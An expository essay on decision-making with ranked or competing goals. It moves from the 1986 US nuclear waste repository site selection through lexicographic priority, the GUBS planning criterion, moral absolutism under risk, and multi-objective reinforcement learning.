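On 28 May 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington announced that the President had approved three sites for characterization, in Nevada, Texas and Washington (The Radioactive Exchange, *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository*, 1986). The Department had chosen Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which ranked first, third and fifth respectively.

The Department of Energy gave its official reasons in *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986). It argued that Hanford ranked last only because of its cost, which the guidelines placed among the least important considerations. It added that the cost estimates were very preliminary, that discounting money spent decades later would reduce them sharply, especially for Hanford, and that studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying any other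 site. The Department also quoted a National Academy of Sciences board, which had reviewed the method and thought it was mainly useful for clarifying a decision, not for making it.

The Department had already tried a range of cost figures, as is reasonable when costs are uncertain, and found that costs still dominated. But its argument for Hanford relied on a ranking that gave cost no weight. A guideline that makes cost the least important consideration doesn't justify ignoring it, and can't determine how much safety or scenery is worth giving up to save $5 billion.

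The choice between Deaf Smith County and Richton Dome was closer. The Department of Energy noted that when it grouped the goals in different ways, Deaf Smith usually ranked among the top three, while Richton varied from first to fourth. Comparing ranks this way is much like counting wins, and some goals counted several times because the groups overlapped. Richton ranked higher than Deaf Smith overall, as well as on safety after closure, health before closure and cost.

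In *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) thought the utility analysis was well done, though they had concerns about its probabilities, questioned two of its scales and disagreed with some of its tradeoffs. They found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing".

The Department's better argument was that the sites should be in different kinds of rock. The 1982 law called for this where practicable, and Hanford was the only site in basalt. If salt turned out to have an unforeseen flaw, a site in another kind of rock might still be usable.

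### Three sites to study, one to build on

The Department of Energy was choosing three sites to study, but the utility analysis rated each site separately, as if the Department were choosing where to build. The three best sites individually may not be the best set. The Department acknowledged this in the foreword.

Suppose each site has a 20 percent chance of proving unsuitable, sites in different rocks fail independently, and sites in salt all fail together. The three top-ranked sites were Yucca Mountain and two in salt, so the chance that none of them would be usable is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Replacing one of the salt sites with Hanford reduces it to 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The difference, 3.2 percent, is the chance that Hanford would be the only usable site. Whether that justifies studying Hanford depends on how bad it would be to have no site and how much more a repository there would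 cost.

Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize for Selecting a Nuclear Repository*, objected that the Department had made its choice without analysing this problem. He compared different sets of three sites, and also strategies for studying sites one after another. By then, characterizing each site was expected to cost $1 billion, so it mattered whether the Department had to study all three.

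In the example, studying Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford together costs $3 billion. If the Department studied them in turn and stopped at the first suitable one, it would always pay for the first study, but would need the second only 20 percent of the time and the third only 4 percent. The expected cost would be $1.24 billion, and the chance of ending up with no site would still be 0.8 percent. However, a failure would cause years of delay, and the Department might stop before finding a better site.

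In December 1987, Congress amended the law and directed the Department to characterize only Yucca Mountain.

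## Strict priority for one goal compared with a finite tradeoff

In the Department of Energy's weighted sum, a difference in cost could outweigh a difference in safety after closure. Under strict priority, any gain on the first goal outweighs every gain on the second. If safety came first, the department would have had to choose a site that scored a hundredth of a point higher on safety, no matter how many billions of dollars more it cost. When results are uncertain, the simplest rule of this kind is to maximize the chance of reaching one goal and ignore everything else.

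As Haddawy and Hanks showed, this rule always agrees with expected utility only if there is one utility for success and one for failure. It is easy to see why two values are enough. If success is worth *H* and failure is worth *L*, a plan that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected utility of

*L* + *p*(*H* − *L*),

which rises with *p* and depends on nothing else.

To see why no other utility function works, suppose some successes are better than others, so that a delivery costing $10 is better than one costing $1,000. One plan is certain to deliver for $1,000, and another delivers for $10 but fails with a small probability *ε*. The first plan is always more likely to succeed. But as *ε* shrinks, the expected utility of the second approaches that of a certain $10 delivery, so the second plan is better when *ε* is small enough. The same problem arises if some failures are worse than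 others. If wrecking the truck is worse than leaving it at the depot, then leaving it there is better than a trip that almost always ends in a wreck, even though only the trip could succeed.

### The dual rule and the river

Planning researchers usually want an agent to reach its goal at the lowest expected cost. But the agent might enter a dead end, a state from which it can't reach the goal, and then it accumulates cost forever. If no plan is sure to avoid dead ends, every plan has infinite expected cost, so the agent can't use expected cost to choose between them. A common alternative is the dual rule, which picks the plan with the highest chance of success and breaks ties by the lowest average cost over the runs that succeed.

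*GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) illustrates the problem with the dual rule. A person wants to cross a river that ends in a deadly waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is completely safe. The person can also walk a shorter distance upstream and swim, but each stroke has an 80 percent chance of moving them one step across and a 20 percent chance of letting the current carry them one step towards the waterfall. Under this rule, the person always walks to the bridge, because no swim is completely safe.

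Suppose the river is five strokes wide and the current carries a swimmer downstream one metre at a time. Someone who walks *y* metres before swimming drowns if the current carries them *y* metres downstream before they have crossed. The chance of drowning is about 2 percent after walking 5 metres, one in 22,000 after 10 metres and one in 21 billion after 20 metres. Under the dual rule, the person walks another 9,980 metres to remove the remaining risk.

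Freire and Delgado prove that for any cost *L*, however large, and any probability *δ*, however small, there is a problem in which the dual rule accepts more than *L* in extra cost to raise the probability of success by less than *δ*. In their proof, the rule picks a plan that always succeeds and costs more than *L* + 1 over a plan that costs 1 and fails with a probability below *δ*.

### A penalty for giving up, or a discount

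One way to avoid infinite costs is to let the agent give up at any time by paying a fixed penalty *D*. If a plan costs *C* and then fails with probability 1 − *p*, its expected cost is roughly

*C* + (1 − *p*)*D*,

so each percentage point of success is worth a hundredth of *D*.

In any one problem, a large enough penalty *D* for failure makes the agent prefer the plan with the highest chance of success. The size needed depends on the plans' costs. Suppose one plan succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds 89 percent of the time at a cost of 1. The first is better only if *D* is above 99,900. If both costs were ten times as high, *D* would have to be above 999,000.

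A fixed penalty can also give failure a higher utility than success. If *D* is 5,000 and the bridge is the only way across the river, the agent gives up at once, because quitting reduces its utility less than the walk would.

Another way is to discount later costs, multiplying each step's cost by one more factor of *γ* than the last, where *γ* is slightly below 1. At *γ* = 0.99, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to a discounted total of only 100. But a 10,000-step walk to the bridge also has a discounted cost of almost exactly 100, so reaching the bridge looks no better than being stuck forever. Even swimming after walking one metre, with a 67 percent chance of drowning, would look better than the bridge, since its expected discounted cost is about 69.

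Moving *γ* closer to 1 helps in any given problem if the reward for reaching the goal is also large enough. But Freire and Delgado show that no single value of *γ* or *D* guarantees the highest chance of success in every problem.

### A fixed bonus for success

Freire and Delgado's own rule is called GUBS, for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It gives each run a utility of

*U* = *u*(*C*) + *K* if the agent reaches the goal, and *U* = *u*(*C*) if not,

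where *C* is the total cost of the run and *K* is a fixed bonus. The function *u* falls as cost rises but always stays between a lowest value *u*ₘᵢₙ and a highest value *u*ₘₐₓ. The agent then maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way.

If *K* is greater than the range of *u*, every success is better than every failure. For a success at any cost *C* and a failure at any cost *C*′,

*u*(*C*) + *K* > *u*ₘᵢₙ + (*u*ₘₐₓ − *u*ₘᵢₙ) = *u*ₘₐₓ ≥ *u*(*C*′).

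Between two successes the bonus cancels, so the cheaper one is better.

Strict priority is a much stronger demand than Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal, which compares outcomes only when everything else is equal. Any positive *K* satisfies their definition. If *K* is larger than the range of *u*, the hungry monkey should prefer a bad banana after a whole day's work to no banana and a day of rest. A user who finds that absurd should choose a smaller *K*.

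Even with a large *K*, GUBS doesn't give strict priority to the chance of success. Take the river again, with a cost of 1 for each metre or stroke, and let *u*(*C*) = e^(−0.001*C*), which ranges from 1 down towards 0. If drowning counts as an infinite cost, the best plans are as follows:

| *K* | Walk before swimming | Chance of drowning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 metres | 1 in 6,000 |
| 100 | 11 metres | 1 in 80,000 |
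| 10,000 | 15 metres | 1 in 18 million |

In every row, a safe crossing is better than drowning, however long the walk. But a slightly higher risk of drowning is acceptable if it saves enough walking, and *K* determines how much is enough.

### How much probability a saving can buy

Suppose one plan reaches the goal with probability *p*, and a cheaper one does so with a lower probability *q*. Write *R* for the range of *u*. In the worst case, the first plan is so expensive that its cost utility is always *u*ₘᵢₙ, so its expected utility is at least

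*u*ₘᵢₙ + *Kp*.

In the best case, the cheaper plan costs nothing when it succeeds. Freire and Delgado assume that a failed run goes on paying forever and so has a cost utility of *u*ₘᵢₙ. The cheaper plan's expected utility is then at most

*q* *u*ₘₐₓ + (1 − *q*) *u*ₘᵢₙ + *Kq*.

The cheaper plan can be better only if the second expression is larger than the first, which simplifies to

*q* / *p* > *K* / (*R* + *K*).

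For chances of 0.90 and 0.89 with *R* = 1, a bonus of 89 is enough to rule out the cheaper plan. If *u* runs from 0 to 1, the surer plan is worth at least 0.90 × 89 = 80.1, and the cheaper one is worth at most 0.89 × (89 + 1), which is also 80.1. The surer plan wins because a successful run has a finite cost, so its *u* is slightly above 0. The same bonus is enough whether the surer plan costs a thousand or a billion, whereas the penalty for giving up had to grow with the costs.

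The assumption about failed runs matters when a failed run might use few resources, as when a truck turns back at a flooded road. The cheaper plan could then be worth as much as *u*ₘₐₓ + *Kq*, and the condition becomes *p* − *q* < *R*/*K*. In the same example, *K* would have to be 100 instead of 89 to rule out the cheaper plan.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who must be at an airport by 11 p.m. The chance of success is 99.9 percent if the traveller leaves now, 99.8 percent if they leave in two hours, and zero if they stay at home. With *R* = 1, any *K* of 998 or more guarantees that the traveller leaves now. A smaller *K* can allow the later departure if waiting saves enough. Crispino and colleagues report that GUBS is one of only two known rules that trade probability against cost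 and can still guarantee any chosen minimum for the ratio *q*/*p* across all problems.

### Remembering the cost already paid

Under GUBS, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already spent. Suppose *u*(*C*) = e^(−0.1*C*) and *K* = 1, and the agent has two ways to finish its task. The quick way costs 5 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the safe way costs 30 and always succeeds. An agent that has spent nothing should take the quick way, which is worth

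0.9 × (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 1.45,

while the safe way is worth 1 + e^(−3) = 1.05. If the agent has already spent 30, the same calculation gives 0.93 for the quick way and 1.00 for the safe one. The switch comes at a past cost of about 16.

This happens because each unit of cost matters less as the total grows, while the bonus for success stays the same. A plan therefore has to specify what the agent should do in each place at each level of past cost, which can enormously increase the number of cases. The agent needs to remember past costs because its utility is not linear in the total, so this is not the sunk-cost fallacy, though it may look like it. The user has to judge whether the curve is right, and may not think that an extra hour matters less at the end of a long day.

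In *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) kept the number of cases finite when *u* is exponential by proving that the best plan stops changing once past cost exceeds some level. Beyond that level, the agent should maximize its chance of success and use cost only to break ties, as strict priority requires. Their program finds this final plan first, then works backwards through lower levels of past cost. It needs a lot of memory when the level at which plans stop changing is high. But in two test problems, plans that could change at only five levels of past cost did almost as well as the best plan.

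Later algorithms are designed to avoid some of this work. One, eGUBS-AO*, combines the exact method with heuristic search. Crispino and colleagues' program chooses one action at a time instead of building a complete plan in advance. It simulates many runs from the agent's current position, scores each by its total cost and whether it reached the goal, and picks the action with the highest average score. This gives an approximate answer quickly, and the agent repeats the process after each step.

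### What the river experiments found

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a simulated river with a bridge route that always succeeded and cost 201. They varied the chance that the current would carry a swimmer downstream on each stroke, from 40 to 80 percent. With *K* equal to the range of *u*, the bound guarantees only a 50 percent chance of success, but the plans they found succeeded more than 96 percent of the time.

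In a comparison over many settings, GUBS, the penalty and the discount gave similar combinations of average cost and chance of success in the two gentler rivers. In the roughest river, GUBS had a lower chance of success for the same average cost.

The likely reason is the curve Freire and Delgado used, e^(−0.1*C*), which makes the agent favour gambles on cost. The agent even prefers a coin flip between costs of 0 and 100 to a guaranteed cost of 10. Since it isn't trying to minimize average cost, it can do badly by that measure. The gap shrank when they used flatter curves.

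The 2019 experiments added a 1 percent chance of falling into the river at each step along the bank, so there was no longer a perfectly safe route. The strict rule below first maximizes the chance of success, then the expected utility of cost.

| Distance to bridge | Rule | Chance of success | Average cost of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Strict | 92.1% | 47.8 |
| 50 | GUBS | 91.7% | 38.7 |
| 100 | Strict | 96.1% | 94.0 |
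| 100 | GUBS | 95.9% | 61.6 |

On the longer river, lowering the probability of success by 0.2 percentage points cut the average cost by about a third. Many people would accept that tradeoff for a delivery, but perhaps not if failure meant drowning. The experiments show that the tradeoff is possible, but the user still has to choose *K* and the curve.

### Lexicographic expected utility

The dual rule is a natural extension of expected utility in which each outcome has a pair of numbers instead of one. A success at cost *C* gets (1, −*C*) and a failure gets (0, 0). We average each number separately over the possible outcomes, compare plans by the first average, and use the second only to break ties. The first average is the chance of success. If two plans have the same chance, the second average favors the one with the lower expected cost when it succeeds, so this procedure ranks plans exactly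 as the dual rule does.

This is an example of lexicographic expected utility, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without the continuity axiom. If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences meet the other axioms, with independence covering indifference as well as preference, each outcome gets a list of numbers. The agent ranks lotteries by the average of the first number, using the second to break ties, and so on down the list.

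The preferences in the river example violate the continuity axiom. Crossing after a short walk is better than crossing after a long one, and both are better than drowning. Continuity therefore requires that some gamble between the short walk and drowning be better than crossing for certain after the long walk. But any chance of drowning, however small, lowers the first average below 1, and a shorter average walk cannot make up for that.

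Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* shows why keeping one number per outcome and giving the worst outcome a utility of minus infinity fails. A doctor has three drugs that would all cure a patient but could cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. If each outcome instead has a list of numbers, with the first representing whether the patient dies, the average of that first number differs between the drugs, and the safest drug ranks highest.

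A drawback of lists is that the second number matters only when the averages of the first number are exactly equal. Real plans almost never have exactly the same chance of success, so the second goal would hardly ever affect the choices of an agent that follows the rule literally.

### Absolute duties under risk

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they treat a duty as absolute. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers theories on which some reasons for action outweigh any amount of a lesser good, such as the view that it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever good it might do. He asks how such a theory should handle an act that has only a chance of breaking the duty.

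If a duty with strict priority forbids any act that has some chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything, because whatever a person does today might break a promise they have forgotten. If it forbids only acts that the agent is certain will break it, it almost never applies. Most of the debate is therefore about setting a probability threshold. An act more likely than that to break the duty is forbidden whatever its benefits, while the benefits can justify an act that is less likely to break it.

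Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that thresholds give wrong answers when risks combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their main case. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The bystander's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. The bystander can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

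Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and each skier has an independent 6 percent chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier alone is then permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6 percent, so shooting both is forbidden.

One reply is to judge each shot separately. Then the bystander may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe. The opposite reply is to count all the risks a person takes, but this would make criminal justice impossible. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, or one in 10,000 if the threshold is 10 percent. If every convicted defendant had just under that chance of being innocent, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass 10 percent after little more than a thousand convictions. If each juror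 counted only their own past verdicts, two jurors in the same trial could need different standards of proof.

Some defenders of thresholds apply them to each possible victim instead of to the total risk. The bystander may then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than a 6 percent chance of being wrongly killed. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A threshold of 10 percent per person forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of being killed.

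Thresholds also seem arbitrary, because it is hard to say why a risk of 27 percent should be acceptable and one of 28 percent forbidden. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. In one example, someone wants to go to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than anything that isn't a duty, and breaking one is worse than anything that isn't a duty. If the chance that they promised is at least 50 percent, painting is the better choice, because it is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Below 50 percent this argument doesn't apply, because the game is more likely than painting to be at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon with no promise broken.

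The argument gives a reason for a particular threshold, but that threshold is very high for some duties. If it applied to criminal trials, courts could convict defendants who had a 49 percent chance of being innocent.

Other philosophers keep the lists of numbers but ignore very small risks, so that the first goal no longer decides everything. Chad Lee-Stronach defends strict priorities in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), and Martin Smith credits him with pioneering this combination. The proposal requires a way to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. Smith suggests going by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

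### Finite weights for serious wrongs

An absolutist can also use ordinary expected utility by capping the value of the lesser good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, and saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong, but an act with up to a 10 percent risk of killing one can be justified if it saves enough people. GUBS has the same structure, with *K* corresponding to the wrong of killing and *u* to the value of saving lives.

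The limit also changes how risks combine. Suppose saving either group from its avalanche is worth 70, while a 6 percent chance of killing an innocent person subtracts 60. Taking either shot alone is right. But saving both groups can't be worth more than 100, and the two risks together subtract 120, so the bystander should shoot only one skier. These judgments are consistent because once the first group is safe, saving the second adds at most 30, though that is a strange reason to let ten people die. Smith similarly objects that such limits put different values on different people's wellbeing.

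Huemer recommends replacing absolute priority with finite weights. Each reason gets a finite weight, and a chance *p* of committing a wrong counts as *p* times its full weight. If killing an innocent person is as bad as failing to save 1,000 people, a shot that saves ten is right when the chance that the person shot is innocent is below 1 percent. Two such shots save twice as many people and double the expected harm, so if each is right, both are. This view also implies that killing someone known to be innocent would be right if it saved 1,001 others. Absolutists reject this, but Huemer doubts that any evidence favors their view over a moderate one, on which only extreme circumstances can outweigh a person's rights.

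## Averages, weighted sums and decisions made in sequence

An agent with finite weights usually applies them in a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can miss reasonable options.

Suppose a relief plane makes one flight a week to supply two villages. It can deliver a full week's food to either the north village or the south village. It can also land halfway between them, but then each village can collect only 40 percent of what it needs. The three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), with the north village's share listed first.

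### The flight that no weights pick

If the north village has a weight of *w* and the south village has a weight of 1 − *w*, the north flight scores *w*, the south flight scores 1 − *w*, and the split flight scores 0.4*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), which is always 0.4. Since either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, one of the other flights always scores higher than the split flight. Yet the split flight is on the Pareto frontier, and it is the only flight that brings food to both villages.

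A graph with one village's share along each axis shows why. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The best flight is the last one the line touches as it slides away from the origin without turning. The split flight, at (0.4, 0.4), lies on the origin's side of the segment joining the other two, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the line always touches at least one of them after passing it. If the split flight could supply 60 percent to each village, it would lie beyond the segment and would be best whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6.

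Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours an option in a concave (inward-bending) region of the frontier. The job offer that no fixed tradeoff rate ranked first was in such a region.

If every weight is positive, maximizing a weighted sum never leads to a dominated option, because the option that dominates it has a higher sum. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses this classical result in its proofs.

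Other formulas can pick the split flight. Chebyshev scalarization measures how far an option falls short of the ideal on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest result is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest shortfall is 1 for both the north and south flights and 0.6 for the split flight, so the split flight wins. In *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) used a version of this formula so that their search could reach such parts of the frontier. They applied it to brachytherapy, which treats tumours with radiation sources inside the body and has to spare nearby organs. For one case of cervical cancer, their method returned a handful of plans, including one that dominated the results of the real treatment.

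### Tossing a coin

Suppose the pilot tosses a fair coin each week to choose between the north and south flights. Each village gets half its food on average, so the average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better for both villages than (0.4, 0.4). By changing the coin's bias, the pilot can reach any average on the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

If only averages matter, the coin toss dominates the split flight, so the split flight is no longer on the frontier. Every average still on the frontier now has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, though it may tie with others. With equal weights, every point on the segment scores 0.5, so the weights give no reason to prefer a fair coin to flying north every week.

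*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents that act indefinitely and care about each goal's average cost per step. The averages that an agent can achieve form a flat-sided shape without dents, and each corner comes from a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that involves no randomness. Suppose an agent has *K* goals and always prefers a lower average cost on any of them, other things equal. Then its best policy is a random mixture of at most *K* of these corner policies, even if its preferences don't follow a weighted sum. With two goals, the agent therefore needs at most two corner policies and can choose between them with a biased coin.

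### Utility of the average and average utility

Suppose the relief agency's utility is the product of the two villages' shares, so a flight is worth nothing if either village gets no food. The agency can apply this to the coin toss in two ways. It can average each village's share over the possible results and then multiply the averages, which gives the utility of the average. Or it can multiply the shares for each result and then average the products, which gives the average utility.

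| Choice | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| North flight | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| South flight | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Split flight | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fair coin between north and south | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

The coin toss has the highest utility of the average but ties for the lowest average utility. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a separate reward for each goal, call the first measure the scalarized expected return and the second the expected scalarized return. The two are always equal when the utility function is a weighted sum. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that a program can then combine the rewards into one number at each step and treat the task as an ordinary single-goal problem.

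Average utility is the expected utility of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The utility of the average violates their independence axiom, because it gives a coin toss between two equally bad flights a higher value than either flight. Because it depends only on each goal's average, it also gives the same value to the dispatcher's plan X, which makes both deliveries or neither, and plan Y, which makes exactly one, even if the medicine is nearly useless without the food.

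Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an example of a decision that suits each measure. A patient who will have a treatment only once should care about the average utility of the possible results, because no later treatments will balance out a bad result. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day can reasonably apply its utility function to its system's average power use, speed and delay.

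The relief flights show how repetition connects the two measures. Suppose food keeps well, and the agency cares only about each village's average share over *n* weeks. If the pilot tosses a fair coin every week, the expected product of those two averages is

¼ × (1 − 1/*n*).

This is 0 for one week, 0.125 for two, 0.167 for three and 0.225 for ten. From three weeks onwards, tossing a coin is therefore better than the split flight, which is worth 0.16. As *n* grows, the expected utility of the long-run result approaches 0.25, the utility of the average. The pilot could also simply alternate between the villages, which gives exactly 0.25 over any even number of weeks.

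However, repetition doesn't help if the food spoils within a week. A surplus this week can't feed anyone next week, so alternating leaves one village hungry every time. The agency should apply its utility function to each week separately, and the split flight is best however many weeks there are. Mertens and colleagues describe this as a third way to measure utility, in which the agent applies the utility function at every step and adds up the results. Their example is a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so one violent crash is more dangerous than many gentle bumps with the same total force.

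Sometimes all three measures matter in the same problem. Mertens and colleagues imagine a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for 30 days. Ignoring random variation, the most toxic task exposes the most skilled worker to a dose of 17.5 a day, the second most skilled to 28 and the least skilled to 56. The harm from a single day's exposure rises fastest at a dose of about 25, and the harm from the month's total exposure rises fastest at about 400.

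If the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the company can keep every daily dose below 25, but that worker's monthly total is 525. Giving the task to the second worker on some days lowers this total, but exposes the second worker to 28 on each of those days. The company should also consider average exposure over many months, because small doses can do damage over years. Mertens and colleagues report that each of these three measures leads to a different schedule, and that combining them leads to another.

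### How past gains affect the next step

Suppose the plane will make two flights, the food keeps, and utility is the product of the total amounts that the two villages receive. The table shows the final utility for each pair of flights:

| Delivered by the first flight | Then north | Then south | Then split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

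The best second flight is different in each row. If the villages have received totals of *a* and *b*, one more unit for the north village raises the product by *b*, and one more unit for the south village raises it by *a*. With a weighted sum, an extra unit for a village always adds the same amount, so earlier deliveries don't affect the choice. An agent using GUBS, the rule with a fixed bonus for success, had to keep track of its past costs because they also affected which choice was best.

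An agent that knows exactly what each action will bring can choose the whole sequence in advance, but when rewards are uncertain, it needs to keep track of what it has received. Vamplew and Foale (2026) illustrate this with a two-step problem in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and at the second step the agent can choose either reward. Its utility is the smaller of its totals for the two objectives.

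An agent that remembers its first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), which has a utility of 4. Without that memory, any way of choosing is wrong half the time. A wrong choice leaves one total at 0, so the average utility is 2. The utility of the average is easier to maximize here, because tossing a coin at the second step gives average totals of (4, 4), and so a utility of 4, without memory. But an agent that can't randomize may need memory even for this measure.

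The usual solution is to add the running totals to the agent's description of its situation. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent must then go on receiving rewards after it has finished learning, a consequence that researchers had overlooked. An ordinary agent with one reward can learn a fixed policy and then run without any reward signal, but an agent that acts on its totals needs the rewards to keep those totals up to date.

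Measuring rewards is easy in a video game but can be expensive for a robot. In training, a robot that folds clothes or handles liquids may rely on thermal cameras, motion sensors and other equipment to measure its rewards, and this equipment may not be available where the robot is later used.

One remedy is a model that predicts the rewards from what the robot can observe, but it may predict only their average. In the two-step problem, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, which never happens and doesn't help the agent make its second choice. Vamplew and Foale add another route that always ends with totals of (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should take the original route, for a utility of 4 instead of 3, but one that has only the model's predictions should take the new route, for a utility of 3 instead of an average of 2. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the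 agent with the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later.

### Goals with different discount rates

History can also matter when the agent simply adds up its goals. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. But the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Adding the discounted values gives these totals:

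| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, the person values tomorrow's play at 0.25 and tomorrow's work at 0.27. But if the person repeats the calculation tomorrow, the values will be 0.5 and 0.3 again, and playing for one more day will look best. Someone who recalculates every day never works, and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

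Pitis proves that no choice of weights can avoid this kind of problem in general. He assumes that the preferences for each goal, and the combined preferences, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They must also be consistent over time, so that the agent ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will rank them tomorrow. He also assumes that two plans that are equally good for every goal are equally good overall, that every goal affects the combined preferences, and that the goals may have any discount rates. Preferences may depend on the current situation but not on how the agent reached it.

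By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the goals' values, with the same weights in every situation. Consistency over time requires each value, including the combined one, to equal a reward for the current action plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Two goals have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and discount factors *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, and their combination has discount factor *γ*.

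Now take three plans, *P*, *Q* and *R*, that would start tomorrow. For goal 1, *P* is better than *R* and *R* is better than *Q*, while for goal 2 the order is reversed. Some lottery between *P* and *Q* is exactly as good as *R* for goal 1. The preferences can be chosen so that the value of this lottery for goal 2 differs from that of *R* by some nonzero amount *d*.

Suppose the agent takes the same action today and then follows either the lottery or *R*. Today's reward cancels, and so does goal 1. There are two ways to calculate how much better the lottery is, seen from today:

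- Discount goal 2 first and then apply its weight, which gives *w*₂*γ*₂*d*.
- Combine the goals as of tomorrow and then discount the total, which gives *γw*₂*d*.

These must be equal, so *γ* = *γ*₂. Repeating the argument with a lottery exactly as good as *R* for goal 2 gives *γ* = *γ*₁. The combination can therefore satisfy all the conditions only if the two goals have the same discount factor.

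Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights are 0.5 and 0.9 on the second day. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, just as they were when the person made the plan, so the person works. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each goal. If the discount factors never change, it can instead calculate the weights from the number of days that have passed.

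The proof shows that at least one assumption must be rejected, but not which one. Someone doesn't have to accept the conclusion if they reject the condition about plans that are equally good for every goal, on the grounds that the value of one goal can depend on another.

Pitis acknowledges that consistency over time also has a drawback, because the first day's preferences control all later days. As a compromise, he suggests that the agent gradually replace its old weights with new ones. In his example, the person slowly comes to value only occasional play. If the person keeps 90 percent of the old weights at each step, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for following those preferences forever and 2.635 for ignoring past weights.

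### Whether one reward is enough

These results are relevant to a dispute about agents with many goals. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize a single reward. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, make tools, persuade people to help and set up a company.

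This is mainly a claim about the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing one goal. Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture and support it with examples such as AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. They assume that the environment is rich enough to require many abilities and that the agent is very good at learning.

Some researchers say that a single reward can represent an agent's weighted combinations of goals, tradeoffs over time and attitudes to risk, and that some reward can induce any given behaviour. The second claim is weak because someone must know the right behaviour before choosing the reward.

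Vamplew and colleagues reply that combining rewards by a weighted sum rules out options like the split flight, and that no single number can represent strict priority. They add that one reward is a special case of a list of rewards, so methods designed for lists also work for one reward, but not the reverse.

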